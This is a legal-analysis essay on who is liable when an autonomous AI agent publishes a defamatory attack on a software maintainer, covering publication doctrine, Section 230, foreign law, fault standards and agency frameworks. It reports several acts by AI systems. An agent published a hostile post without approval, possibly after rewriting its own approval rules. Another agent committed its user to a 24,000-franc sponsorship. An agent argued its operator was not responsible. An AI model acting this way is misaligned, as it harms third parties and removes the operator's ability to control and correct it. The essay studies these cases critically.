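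Two readers of The Shamblog came close to drawing this distinction in their comments on the operator's statement. One compared the operator to somebody who pulls a trigger without looking and then denies responsibility for what the bullet hit. The other thought the operator's conduct was more like leaving a gun where a monkey could find it. The first comparison describes an intentional act by someone who doesn't know what the result will be, and the second describes negligence.

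Under the Restatement, a person is also liable for the continued publication of a defamatory statement if they know it is on property they control and intentionally and unreasonably fail to remove it. The standard example is *Hellar v. Bianco*, a California case from 1952. Someone had written on the wall of a tavern's men's room about a woman's sexual conduct. Her husband phoned and demanded that the writing be removed, but the bartender was busy, and it was still there later that evening. The appeals court held that a jury could find the tavern's owners had republished it.

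### Authors, publishers, distributors and conduits

The law expects different things of people depending on how they handled the words.

| Rank | Example | What they must know about the content |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The writer of an article | Nothing extra, since authors know what they wrote |
| Publisher | A newspaper or book publisher | Nothing extra, since publishers can check before they print |
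| Distributor | A bookshop or library | That it is defamatory, or facts that should have told them so |
| Mere conduit | A telephone company | Usually not liable, in some courts even if it knows |

The first two still have the ordinary defences, including lack of fault. Distributors get more protection because a bookseller who had to vouch for every book would stock very few.

In *Anderson v. New York Telephone* (1974), a man rented equipment from the telephone company and used it to play recorded accusations against a bishop to anyone who called the number. The company learned what the recordings contained and left the line connected. New York's highest court held that the company had not published them, since it had only leased out the equipment. A conduit can therefore be protected even when it knows what it is carrying. That reasoning did not cover the man who made the recordings, even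 though a machine played them to callers.

### The operator

The operator has the weakest claim to be only a carrier. They set up a public website and told the agent to post on it often and to answer comments without asking them first. A newspaper owner who ordered the staff to print whatever arrived would be the publisher of all of it, including what the owner hadn't read.

The operator could argue that they intended to communicate progress reports and had no idea the site would carry an attack on anybody, like a bookseller who stocks a book without reading it. But a person injured by a book can sue its author and publisher instead of the bookseller. The text on MJ Rathbun's blog had no such author or publisher, unless the model developer counts as one.

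The operator also wrote that they wanted the blog so they could read about what the agent was doing. If they thought they were its only reader, they may not have intended to communicate with anyone else. A court could still find that they published the post through a negligent act, because anyone who sets up a public website should expect strangers to read it. So an operator who ordered a blog and never read it probably did publish the post, though whether they were at fault for its contents is a separate question.

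If an outsider had given the order by impersonating the owner, as a researcher did with the agent Ash, the impostor would be the author and publisher of the accusation. The owner would be a publisher only if their carelessness had let the impostor in, or if they found out about the accusation and left it up.

MJ Rathbun's operator found out about the post at some point. They advised the agent to act more professionally, so they knew about the quarrel, though they may not have opened the post by then. When they came forward, they called it a "takedown blog post", so by that time they knew roughly what it was. They also had access to the site, since they published their own statement there.

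Dickinson cites Volokh for the idea that a person who leaves such a post up may publish it by ratification, or adopting it as their own after the fact. This argument doesn't depend on what the operator intended on 11 February, but it covers only the harm done after ratification, when the post had already reached many of its readers. The argument would also be stronger if someone had pointed out a false statement and asked the operator to remove it. Shambaugh had nowhere to send such a request until the operator made contact.

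### The model developer

A language model composed the post, and the company that trained it could influence what it would write. Shambaugh claimed on The Shamblog that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such a post when someone asks through their websites. If so, developers can make their models refuse, and one could argue that a developer whose model doesn't has contributed to the result. Legal experts quoted in The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix* (2025) thought that developers, platforms and users could each be liable depending on how much the humans were involved, and that developers become the more likely target when the humans did little. That makes sense for an answer nobody could have anticipated, but less so for an agent whose operator deliberately left it unsupervised, because it would reward operators for not monitoring their agents.

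The developer's best reply is that it communicated nothing to a third party. When ChatGPT invented the embezzlement story about Walters, OpenAI's service delivered it to a human reader, Riehl. The company behind MJ Rathbun's model instead returned text to a program on the operator's machine, where apparently no human read it. The first people to read the accusations got them from GitHub, after the operator's software ran the command to upload them. A plaintiff could answer that the company sells its model for this kind of work and can foresee that some of the output will go straight onto the web.

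If the operator ran an open model on their own computer, the developer's case is even stronger, because it never handled the text. Its position would be much like the telephone company's, except that the telephone company knew about the recordings.

### The framework's authors

OpenClaw's contributors did not publish the post, just as the makers of a printing press don't publish what is printed on it. They have less connection to the post than anyone else on the list, because they wrote general-purpose software, gave it away, and never hosted the post.

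A claim that OpenClaw's developers published the post would be weak. The argument for it is that OpenClaw, unlike a printing press, can run a model's commands with nobody watching, so its developers made unattended publishing easy. But the default files included an instruction to ask before posting in public, and MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent not to ask. A claim of unsafe design would be slightly stronger, but it falls under product liability and has its own obstacles, one being that OpenClaw is free.

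### GitHub

GitHub stored the post and sent it to everyone who opened the page, so in the ordinary sense it communicated the post to more people than anyone else did. At common law, though, it would normally count as a distributor, because it hosts far too many pages to read and had no part in choosing this one. It would become liable only once it knew, or had reason to know, that the page was defamatory.

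A complaint would have given GitHub that knowledge, but Shambaugh asked GitHub to leave the agent's account in place. A plaintiff who agrees to a publication generally can't sue over it, so GitHub would cite this request if he ever complained that it had failed to act. The request doesn't help the operator much, since it came after most of the damage.

### Section 230 and the missing other person

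In the United States, a federal statute would probably end a claim against GitHub before a court considered what GitHub knew. The statute grew out of two New York cases about early online services. In 1991, a federal judge treated CompuServe as a distributor because it didn't review what appeared in its forums. In 1995, a state judge treated Prodigy as a publisher because it did moderate its message boards. A service could therefore reduce its liability by ignoring abuse, and Congress wanted services to act on abuse instead.

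Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act followed in 1996. Its central sentence, quoted in *Does Section 230 Protect AI?* (Brown, 2026), prohibits treating a provider or user of an interactive computer service as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". An interactive computer service is, roughly, anything that gives many people access to a server. An information content provider is any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information (*Operational Agency*, 2026).

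Courts usually apply Section 230 through the three-part test from *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, which Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023) sets out. The defendant must be a provider or user of an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information, and the information must come from someone else. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have also applied the protection to distributors, so a host generally remains protected even after it receives a complaint about a post.

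**GitHub** clearly meets the first two parts of the test, because it runs an interactive computer service and a claim over the post would treat it as a publisher. That holds even though GitHub merely left the post alone. One court recently denied protection to a message board, reasoning that a board that doesn't review its posts isn't acting as a publisher. Goldman, in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, called this "clearly wrong", because the statute protects a decision to leave something up as much as a decision to remove it. Even if the court was right, a plaintiff who avoided Section 230 by arguing that GitHub published nothing would have no defamation claim.

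The third part is hard to apply to software, because "another" provider has to be a person or entity and an AI agent is neither. If a court found that software alone had created the post, there would be no other provider, and GitHub would lose its protection even though it had done only what it does for every human blogger. A court would probably avoid that strange result by finding that the operator was responsible at least "in part". GitHub's defence is therefore strongest if the operator counts as a creator of the post.

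**The operator.** Section 230 also protects users, so the operator might invoke it. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that a woman who had reposted someone else's article online was immune, although she had chosen to post it. The operator could argue that the model developer provided the words and that the operator merely had an account.

Courts often ask whether a defendant materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. A neutral instruction, such as to blog often, helps the operator on this test. The character file helps them less, and an order to attack Shambaugh would ruin the defence. Even a hands-off operator has to name another provider as the creator of the post, and the model developer will say that the words came from the operator's files and instructions. Each needs the other to be the creator. Since more than one party can be responsible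 "in part", a court could decide that both are and protect neither. That seems a better reading than one that protects both, which would leave Shambaugh with nobody to sue.

**The model developer.** Most of the scholarly argument has been about developers, and nearly all of it concerns chatbots. The Techdirt article argues that Section 230 should protect them because generative AI isn't exceptional technology and needs no exceptional treatment. The two politicians who wrote Section 230 have said they disagree. An expert quoted in GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* says that a model's output depends "entirely" on its users' instructions, so the users should answer for it. That reasoning works well when a user asks for a libel and gets one, but badly for an operator whose typical message was "respond how you want".

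Opponents point to the definition of a content provider, because a company whose model composes a new sentence looks at least partly responsible for creating it. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* also argues from policy. In ordinary online libel, the victim can't sue the platform but can in theory sue the person who wrote the post. A chatbot's output has no human writer, so if AI companies were immune too, the victim could sue nobody. The argument is weaker for an agent, which still has an operator, though this is of little practical use to the victim if nobody can identify the operator.

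Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley take a position between these in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024), concluding that immunity depends on the technical details of how a system works. A system that copies a sentence from a web page is closer to a search engine than one that makes the sentence up. Goldman, quoted in the magazine Reason, suggests that the law might end up treating a model and its user as "some kind of co-creators", a status with no clear precedent. Jess Miers, another legal scholar quoted there, thinks it is hard to justify holding a company liable when it took reasonable precautions and the user deliberately got around them. That defense would probably not be available for MJ Rathbun, because Shambaugh found no sign of conventional jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training) in the character file.

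### What courts and Congress have done

None of this has produced a ruling that settles whether Section 230 covers text from a language model. In *Walters*, OpenAI won on other grounds. In May 2026, *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* still described the question as unsettled and contrasted this with the Munich decision, which put Google's summaries outside the protections for ordinary search.

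In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to remove Section 230 protection against claims about generative AI. In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under product liability rules. In December 2025, Durbin and Senator Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to repeal Section 230 after two years. Repeal would change GitHub's position the most, because the law would again treat a site like GitHub as a distributor that has to act on complaints. It would change little for a developer or operator whom a court already regarded as the creator of the text.

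Claims about product design are becoming the usual way to sue over harm from AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, and a White House framework for AI law points in the same direction. The institute warns that a company's design is hard to separate from a third party's conduct in generative AI, because both shape the output. Separating them is even harder with an agent, because its own notes and what it reads online also shape the output.

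Scholars also disagree about whether legislatures should act. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) finds it unclear whether an agent that gathers and presents content acts as a platform or a publisher, and calls for legislation. Dickinson would leave the matter to judges. He compares it to early passenger elevators, when courts could apply the ordinary duty of reasonable care but legislatures added detailed rules that soon looked silly. He has a good case on publication, since the old rules about tavern walls and telephone lines fit an agent's operator fairly well. But those rules don't define "another" in a statute, which Congress could clarify in one sentence.

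Satterfield (2026), in *When AI defames, is a human to blame?*, reported in November on a pending defamation case that involves a University of Tennessee coach and tests the law on AI-generated content. Whether a ruling would help with agents depends on how the content reached the public. If a person read the AI's text and chose to post it, that person published it in the ordinary way, and the ruling would add little. If the defendant left the posting to software, the case would raise the same problem as that of MJ Rathbun's operator.

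### Page owners in Australia

Australian law defines publication much more broadly. Dylan Voller, a former youth detainee, sued several media companies over comments that members of the public had left under news stories on the companies' Facebook pages. The companies argued that they had not published the comments because they neither knew of them nor intended to convey them. The High Court of Australia rejected this argument by five votes to two in *Fairfax Media v Voller* (2021). It held that the companies had encouraged and assisted the publication of the comments by setting up public pages and posting stories that invited comment, and that they could be publishers without knowing what a comment contained. The court did not decide whether the comments were defamatory or whether the companies had a defence.

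The operator of MJ Rathbun would be in a worse position than the media companies, which only invited strangers to write on a page. The operator ran the software that wrote the posts and told it to write often. The two dissenting judges would have held the companies liable only for comments more closely connected to their own posts, but an operator who writes the instructions for a blog has a close connection to what appears on it. In Australia, "I did not review the blog post" would be a weak argument against being its publisher, though it might matter to a defence.

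Several Australian states and territories have since softened the rule for hosts of other people's words. Since July 2024, New South Wales has given online intermediaries a defence if they offer an accessible way to complain and take reasonable steps within seven days of a complaint. GitHub could use this defence for the post. It is less clear whether the operator could, because the defence requires that someone else posted the statement. Section 230 has the same gap.

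European Union platform law has the same gap. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Digital Services Act, which governs when online services must remove unlawful content, assumes that a user supplied the content. The paper cites an argument by Hacker, Engel and Mauer that text produced jointly by a user and a platform's own AI falls outside the act. It also describes a hypothetical company that tells an AI agent to promote its business and lets the agent decide what to post. As far as anyone knows, GitHub did not supply MJ Rathbun's model, so it is easier to treat the operator as the user and the post as theirs.

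### The English defence for website operators

In England, section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 gives the operator of a website a defence to a claim over a statement on the site if it shows that it did not post the statement. The operator here is the website's host, not the person who runs an agent. The claimant can defeat the defence by showing that they could not identify the poster well enough to sue, that they sent the operator a proper notice of complaint, and that the operator failed to respond as the regulations require.

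Under the regulations, the website has 48 hours, not counting weekends, to forward the complaint to whoever posted the statement. That person has five days to answer. If they don't answer, or want to keep the statement up but won't give the website their name and address, the website must remove it within another 48 hours to keep its defence. If they give those details and refuse to take the statement down, it can stay up, and the claimant can ask a court to order the website to disclose the poster's name and address.

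If Shambaugh had sent GitHub such a notice on Wednesday 11 February, the day of the attack, GitHub would have had until Friday 13 February to forward it to the operator. The operator would have had until Wednesday 18 February to answer, and GitHub until Friday 20 February to remove the post if no satisfactory answer came. The operator came forward after six days, within that period. The process would have been slow for a post that spread within hours, but it would have forced the operator to either give GitHub a name or lose the post.

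An agent that controls the account's email could receive the forwarded complaint and answer it. But it has no name or postal address of its own to give, and a website that accepted an obviously false one would risk losing its defence. If the website had no way to contact the poster, it would have to remove the statement within 48 hours of the complaint. The English procedure therefore depends on whether a person will put their name to the post, and doesn't need to settle whether the agent or its operator wrote it.

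## Fault when no human read the post

Even if a court found that the operator had published the post about Shambaugh, Shambaugh would still have to prove fault. Fault in American defamation law depends on what the defendant knew about a statement or how carefully they checked it. That test is hard to apply when no human has read the statement. The model wrote the post, but Bloomberg Government notes that an algorithm can't form the intent that liability requires. The operator, if their account is true, didn't know what the post said.

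Actual malice is the harder kind of fault to prove here. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a publisher is reckless only if it in fact had serious doubts about the truth of a statement, and that failing to investigate is not enough. Someone who never read a post cannot have doubted what it said. Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI over ChatGPT output accusing him of embezzlement, argued that the company knew its chatbot made things up. The Georgia judge wanted evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false, and Walters had none.

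Fault matters only for false statements of fact, and the post about Shambaugh was mostly opinion. But suppose it had also falsely accused him of copying the agent's code and merging it under his own name. Who would have been at fault for that accusation?

### Judging conduct instead of thoughts

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose using objective standards instead of looking for a state of mind in the software. These standards either compare what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done, or presume that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions. According to their summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2024), the duty of care falls on the people and organisations that deploy the software.

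The actual malice rule exists so that fear of lawsuits doesn't stop people from discussing public affairs. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no freedom of discussion to protect. Volokh, by contrast, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* that AI output should get as much First Amendment protection as the output of the New York Times, partly because readers benefit from it whether or not the program has a self to express.

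For an unattended blog, Ayres and Balkin have the better argument. MJ Rathbun's operator had nothing to say about Shambaugh, so a duty to read the blog would not have silenced the operator. But a trial court can't set aside the Supreme Court's actual malice rule because its purpose doesn't fit the case well, so a senator whom an agent defamed would probably still have to meet it.

Shambaugh, as a private person, could probably recover for proven harm by showing negligence. He might not need to have warned anyone first, since Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that carelessness in a program's design or operation may be enough. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* lists precautions that a careful developer might take:

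- checking that quotations exist in the training data
- leaving out quotation marks if the model often invents quotations
- having the program recheck any answer that seems to accuse someone of misconduct.

Volokh also considers whether the company thought about the risk. OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 covered hate speech and advice on self-harm but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation.

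Negligence also depends on what a precaution costs. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

In an invented example, reading a post takes five minutes of time worth $40 an hour, so B is $3.33. If one post in 1,000 defames someone and the average loss is $10,000, the expected loss is $10 a post, and the operator should read them all. If a milder character file cuts the risk to one in 10,000, the expected loss is only $1, and reading every post costs more than it saves. But the operator could have the software hold back only the posts that name a real person and read those. If one post in twenty does, the average cost falls to about 17 cents a post, which is worth paying even with the milder file.

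### What a complaint changes

A company that serves millions of users can't predict whom its model will defame, but a complaint can alert it to a specific falsehood. Volokh, in *Large Libel Models?*, tentatively argues that a company that receives such notice and does nothing may meet the actual malice standard. The company would need a system he calls notice-and-blocking, in which staff add the false claim to a table and a filter checks new answers against the table before users see them. The filter would miss some rewordings and block some harmless answers, so Volokh would require only reasonable steps.

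The Volokh Conspiracy supports this with *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), in which the Supreme Court upheld a finding of actual malice against a newspaper. The plaintiff had made recordings available that could have cleared him, and nobody at the paper had listened to them. Volokh argues that an AI company can be liable even if no employee wrote the false words, just as a bookshop can be liable for a book it didn't write once it knows the book is libellous.

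A newer case shows how repeated complaints can put a company on notice. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) describes a suit against Google by Jimmy Keene, a former FBI informant. Keene alleges that Google's AI summaries falsely stated, among other things, that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He says false summaries appeared between 24 May and 27 June 2025, that he complained on 27 May, 31 May and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised each time. On 14 September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let most of the case proceed. If Keene's account is true, someone at Google knew about the problem from 27 May. To show fault before that date, he would have to rely on the design of the system.

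Notice-and-blocking would do less about an agent like MJ Rathbun. A filter for false claims about Shambaugh would protect only Shambaugh, because the next maintainer to reject some code would not have complained yet. The operator could delete the post instead of filtering it. Someone told that a post on their own site contains a false accusation, who could check it against public pull requests in a few minutes, has little excuse for leaving it up. Adams, the Delaware judge in Robby Starbuck's case against Google, notes that courts have treated a refusal to retract as evidence of actual malice.

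### A chatbot as a witness against its maker

Starbuck also has a stranger theory of fault, alleging that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people, including him, whose politics Google's executives dislike. If such a bias existed, the false statements about him would be intentional.

A company has no mind either, so the law requires the plaintiff to show that particular people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Adams calls this bringing the state of mind home to them. The supposed confession would show this only if the AI can examine its own design, found a bias that somebody had put there, and reported it accurately. Google says that manipulative prompts probably produced the answer. The judge declined to rule the theory out before the parties had gathered evidence. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, singles it out as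 a "sensational" theory of actual malice, a word the judge also used.

A chatbot's account of its developer's motives deserves very little weight as evidence, because a chatbot normally can't inspect those motives and may agree with whatever a leading question suggests. Starbuck's letters to Google's legal department are much better evidence, provided they identified the false claims and reached someone who could act on them. Neither side has given the court copies, so the judge doesn't know what they contained.

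An agent's statements about its operator raise the same problem, and the operator's actual messages would be far more reliable.

### Employers without employees

An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee does at work, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the act. Applying that rule to agents would make the operator's ignorance irrelevant, but agency law is hard to apply to software. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the Restatement's definition, which requires both the principal and the agent to agree to the relationship, and a program can't agree. The employer is also liable only if the employee committed a tort, or civil wrong. Defamation requires fault, so the required state of mind would still be missing.

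Some scholars would attribute a state of mind to the agent itself. In *The Defamation Machine*, Grimmelmann asks whether an AI can know anything, and observes that the law already treats corporations as human enough to commit defamation. Gervais and Nay go further in *The Phantom Agent* (2026). In the law firm Jones Walker's summary, they argue that the puzzle disappears "once legal intent is understood functionally rather than metaphysically", because courts have always inferred intent from conduct. This might establish that the agent acted with intent, but an agent has no money to pay damages, so a court would still need a reason to hold the operator or the developer liable.

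Kolt mainly uses agency law to identify what goes wrong when people delegate. One problem is that a broad instruction doesn't specify the limits of the agent's authority. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform. The instruction "Respond how you want" doesn't specify limits either. Employers usually handle such problems with incentives, monitoring and the threat of dismissal, but Kolt doubts that these work on software that acts very fast and for reasons nobody can interpret. Monitoring seems more promising for MJ Rathbun than for most agents, because one person could have read everything it published.

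### Product liability and reputations

Product liability would avoid the question of anyone's state of mind, since a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been careless. The legal scholar Nina Brown has proposed using it for defamation by chatbots, according to Jotwell. However, American product liability mostly covers injuries to people and damage to property, and courts have been reluctant to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product under product liability law.

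The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026, counts software as a product but doesn't cover reputational loss alone. It covers death, personal injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for things people use only for work. Its preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product.

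The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, so a victim of an online attack could still have a claim. Clinical depression would qualify, though the victim would need to show that a defective product caused it. The directive does not cover the loss of a job alone. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which further protects OpenClaw's developers. It applies only to products that reach the market after the deadline, which is ten months too late for Shambaugh.

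### Yao's sorting rule

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, offers the most detailed framework for agents and applies it to the matplotlib case. Yao identifies where an agent departed from its assigned task, then applies the rule courts already use for people who depart from a task in that way.

The framework distinguishes three relationships between a person and an AI system. The person may use the system as a tool and control each step. The two may plan together, with one setting the goal and the other working out or carrying out the steps. Or the system may drift, meaning it pursues something nobody asked for.

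In one example of joint planning, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had never agreed to pay for access this way.

To classify a harmful step, a court would ask four questions of the agent's log:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
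2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as a means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions and declared abilities?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary, for example by affecting a third party, without confirmation?

If the step served the human's goal but was unauthorised, Yao treats the agent like an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor to achieve a result, and leaves the methods to them, is generally not liable for those methods. Yao would look first for liability to whoever built or deployed an agent with so few limits. The answer to the fourth question doesn't change the classification but does create a duty to ask for confirmation.

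If the agent's step can't be traced back to the goal, or the agent has adopted a new final aim, Yao applies the doctrine of frolic and detour. A delivery driver who stops for coffee has made a detour, and the employer remains liable for an accident on the way. A driver who goes to another city to see a friend is on a frolic, and the employer is not liable. By analogy, the user of a drifting agent isn't liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

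Yao divides the matplotlib case into stages. The operator set a lawful goal and left the methods to the agent, which Yao treats as joint planning. When the agent wrote the attack, it moved towards drift. When it published the attack without confirmation, the design of the system became the issue. Yao concludes that operators are more exposed to liability the more freedom they deliberately gave the agent, and more so if they saw signs of trouble and did nothing. In Yao's view, a developer or deployer may be primarily liable if the system let the agent publish such a post without review.

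Applying the four questions strictly is harder. The first, third and fourth are easy to answer, since the operator set a goal, the agent had permission to blog, and it affected a third party without asking. The second depends on why the agent attacked. If it was trying to force matplotlib to merge its code, the attack was a means to the operator's goal. If it was retaliating, it had a new aim. Yao writes that AI intent isn't the key question, but the sorting rule depends on something very similar. Oddly, the rule also frees the operator from liability more completely if the agent was retaliating than if it was trying to get its code merged.

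The framework protects ordinary users well. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* asks whether small businesses with little technical knowledge should bear every risk of the agents they use, including the risk that a sales agent defames a competitor. Someone who buys a finished product and gives it a reasonable task has a good claim to protection. MJ Rathbun's operator, however, assembled the agent from free software and other companies' models, gave it accounts, released a combative character file as its own, and told it not to ask. In Yao's terms, the operator was both user and deployer, so most of the duties that the framework moves from user to deployer would still fall on them.

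*Defamation by AI* proposes a simpler rule. It would hold developers to a stricter standard once they have notice of a specific falsehood, and judge deployers by whether they were negligent in the circumstances. The operator's fault then wouldn't depend on the agent's motive.

### Logs that nobody has

Yao's framework relies on a complete record of prompts, tool calls, approvals and changes to the system. In the MJ Rathbun case, the operator's messages and the session logs, if they still exist, are on the operator's machine, and any requests kept by model companies are spread across several companies.

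Yao expects some records to be missing and would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging. That is sensible when a company sells an agent and keeps poor records. In the matplotlib case, the operator controlled the records, so a court could presume that the missing messages would have hurt the operator, who had good reason to expect a dispute and preserve any remaining records by the time the press picked up the story. But a court can draw such a conclusion only against someone before it, and it would be unfair to draw one against OpenClaw's contributors, who never had the logs.

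Even a complete log might not show whether the agent meant to coerce or retaliate. An agent doesn't have to state its subgoals, and MJ Rathbun's own record of the day, *Two Hours of War*, supports both readings. The log would be much better at showing what the operator typed, when the character file changed, and whether anyone opened the post before it went online. A court could learn a lot from those facts about whether the operator was careless, without classifying the agent's aim.

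### What California's AB 316 removes

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If California law governed Shambaugh's case, neither the operator nor a model developer nor OpenClaw's contributors could use that defence.

The act preserves other defences. A defendant can still offer evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault. Shambaugh would still have to prove that the accusation was false, that the defendant published it with the required fault, and that it harmed him. AB 316 therefore doesn't make an operator liable for everything an agent writes.

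Under the act, an operator can't use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but could still argue that they weren't at fault because they didn't order the post, hadn't read it, and no reasonable person would have expected it. The difference between these arguments may be small in practice. The act mainly stops a defendant from treating the lack of a human order as a complete defence. Courts would probably have reached much the same result without it, since a person who carelessly sets a machine running has never been able to avoid liability by blaming the machine.

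GitHub's terms of service lead to a similar conclusion by contract. They allow machine accounts for automated tasks, but a human must set up each one and accept the terms on its behalf, and its owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". Shambaugh isn't a party to that agreement and probably couldn't sue to enforce it. He could use it as evidence that the operator had agreed to answer for the account, which would make it harder for the operator to claim they thought nobody was responsible for it, but it wouldn't prove that they were careless about a particular sentence.

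### Three versions of the facts

Suppose again that the post had falsely accused Shambaugh of stealing the agent's code, and that a court treats the operator as the post's publisher. In each version below, the operator had set up a public blog and told the agent to reply to comments without asking first. The shares are rough judgements, and a jury could reasonably choose others.

| What happened | Operator's fault | Fault of others | Operator's share |
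|---|---|---|---|
| The operator ordered the attack | Knowing or reckless, depending on the order | Little | Nearly all |
| The operator wrote a combative character file and did not supervise the agent | Negligent | Some, if the model developer skipped reasonable safeguards | Most |
| The agent gradually rewrote a default file | Negligent, but less clearly | More, for a design that lets an agent rewrite its own limits | Perhaps half |

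An order to attack Shambaugh would not automatically prove actual malice. An operator who told the agent to accuse him of theft, knowing that he had stolen nothing, would have published a deliberate lie, but one who wrote "expose this guy" and never read the post might have believed that the agent would stick to the facts. Shambaugh could argue that anyone who orders an attack from a system known to invent things, and then avoids reading it, is deliberately avoiding the truth. This argument is stronger than Walters's, because this operator would have chosen both the target and the hostile tone. If it succeeded, Shambaugh could seek punitive damages and would not have to prove a specific loss.

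In the version with the combative file, proving actual malice would be very difficult, but proving negligence would not, because the operator had made a personal attack more likely and had told the agent to reply without asking. Shambaugh would still have to prove actual harm, which might be difficult. This version best fits the evidence about the character file.

The operator has a better defence if the agent's files drifted. The default files told the agent to ask before acting in public, and an operator might reasonably have expected those rules to stay in place. But OpenClaw's files openly invite the agent to change them, and this operator had told the agent not to ask about comments. If the operator had left every approval rule in place and the agent had deleted them on its own, the operator's share of the fault should fall well below half. Shambaugh might then recover very little. In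 states where each defendant pays only their own share, he would lose any share assigned to a developer he could not successfully sue.

Once the operator learned of the accusation, the differences between the versions would matter less. An operator who had reason to know it was false and left it online would be at fault, no matter who had written the character file.

### The agent's defence of its operator

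In a comment that Shambaugh reprinted on The Shamblog, MJ Rathbun disputed the claim that "the operator is responsible". It argued that an employer can correct, retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, while an agent can only operate within the parameters it was given. It also said that the operator's advice to stop arguing came after the attack, and that an operator can do little to an autonomous agent except add a note to its prompt.

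The agent wrote that a boss who says "don't do that again" afterwards "bears less responsibility than one who preaches restraint beforehand". This seems backwards, since only the boss who urged restraint in advance took a precaution. The agent may have meant that a boss who gives a warning must have seen the danger, while a silent one may not have known about it. But ignorance excuses people only if it was reasonable, and an operator whose released character file included "Don't stand down" had some reason to think about arguments the agent might get into.

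A correction can still reduce blame for what happens next. If MJ Rathbun had attacked a second maintainer, having told it to stop would have counted in its operator's favor, though already knowing what it could do would have counted against them. Similarly, under the US federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff can't use a later precaution to prove earlier negligence, because that would discourage people from fixing things. But the plaintiff can use it to show that the defendant had control, if the defendant denies it.

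The operator did have control, since they could have required approval for posts, withdrawn the agent's GitHub access, restored an old character file or switched the agent off. An employer can't do most of that to an employee. If the agent could act only within the parameters it had been given, whoever set them deserves more of the blame. Nick LeCompte, a reader of The Shamblog, agreed with the agent that operators have few ways to fix an agent's behaviour, since at best they can update SOUL.md and hope that works. LeCompte counted this against people who run such agents, which seems right, because someone who can't correct an agent has more reason not to let it act in public unsupervised.

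### Whether responsibility falls into a gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People are responsible for what they can control and foresee, and nobody fully controls or foresees what a learning machine will do. The machine isn't a moral agent either, so it may cause harm for which nobody is to blame. Alexander and colleagues describe the gap as a mismatch between how we attribute responsibility and how we think we should, and report that some scholars believe today's AI systems have already created one.

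An operator can be at fault without having foreseen the exact post. Yao cites the legal scholar Anat Lior, who argues that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even when a particular failure isn't, just as a dog's owner can foresee that it might bite without knowing whom. MJ Rathbun's operator couldn't have predicted the sentence about Shambaugh's insecurity, but could have predicted that an agent with strong opinions, a blog and frequent rejections might eventually insult someone. People can also be responsible for an act they no longer control because of an earlier choice, as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to get into the car.

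In a comparable case, Ars Technica attributed AI-invented quotations to Shambaugh. No human had made them up or knew they were false, yet the reporter who had used the AI tool apologised and took responsibility, and Shambaugh observed on The Shamblog that readers knew whom to be unhappy with. There was no gap in responsibility, because a named person had a duty to check and had not done so. The agent's operator could also have checked, but no one knew their name. Shambaugh's complaint that the agent is "untraceable, unaccountable" is therefore mainly about identification, since an operator can be fully to blame even if no one can find them.

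Drift might still leave a gap in responsibility. A careful operator could keep the default files, require approval for posts and check the agent every day, and the agent could still find a way around all of this within an hour. The developer could have tested for such behaviour and found none. In that case, perhaps nobody would deserve blame, just as nobody does for some accidents. The law could still make someone pay without finding them at fault, as it does with owners of certain animals.

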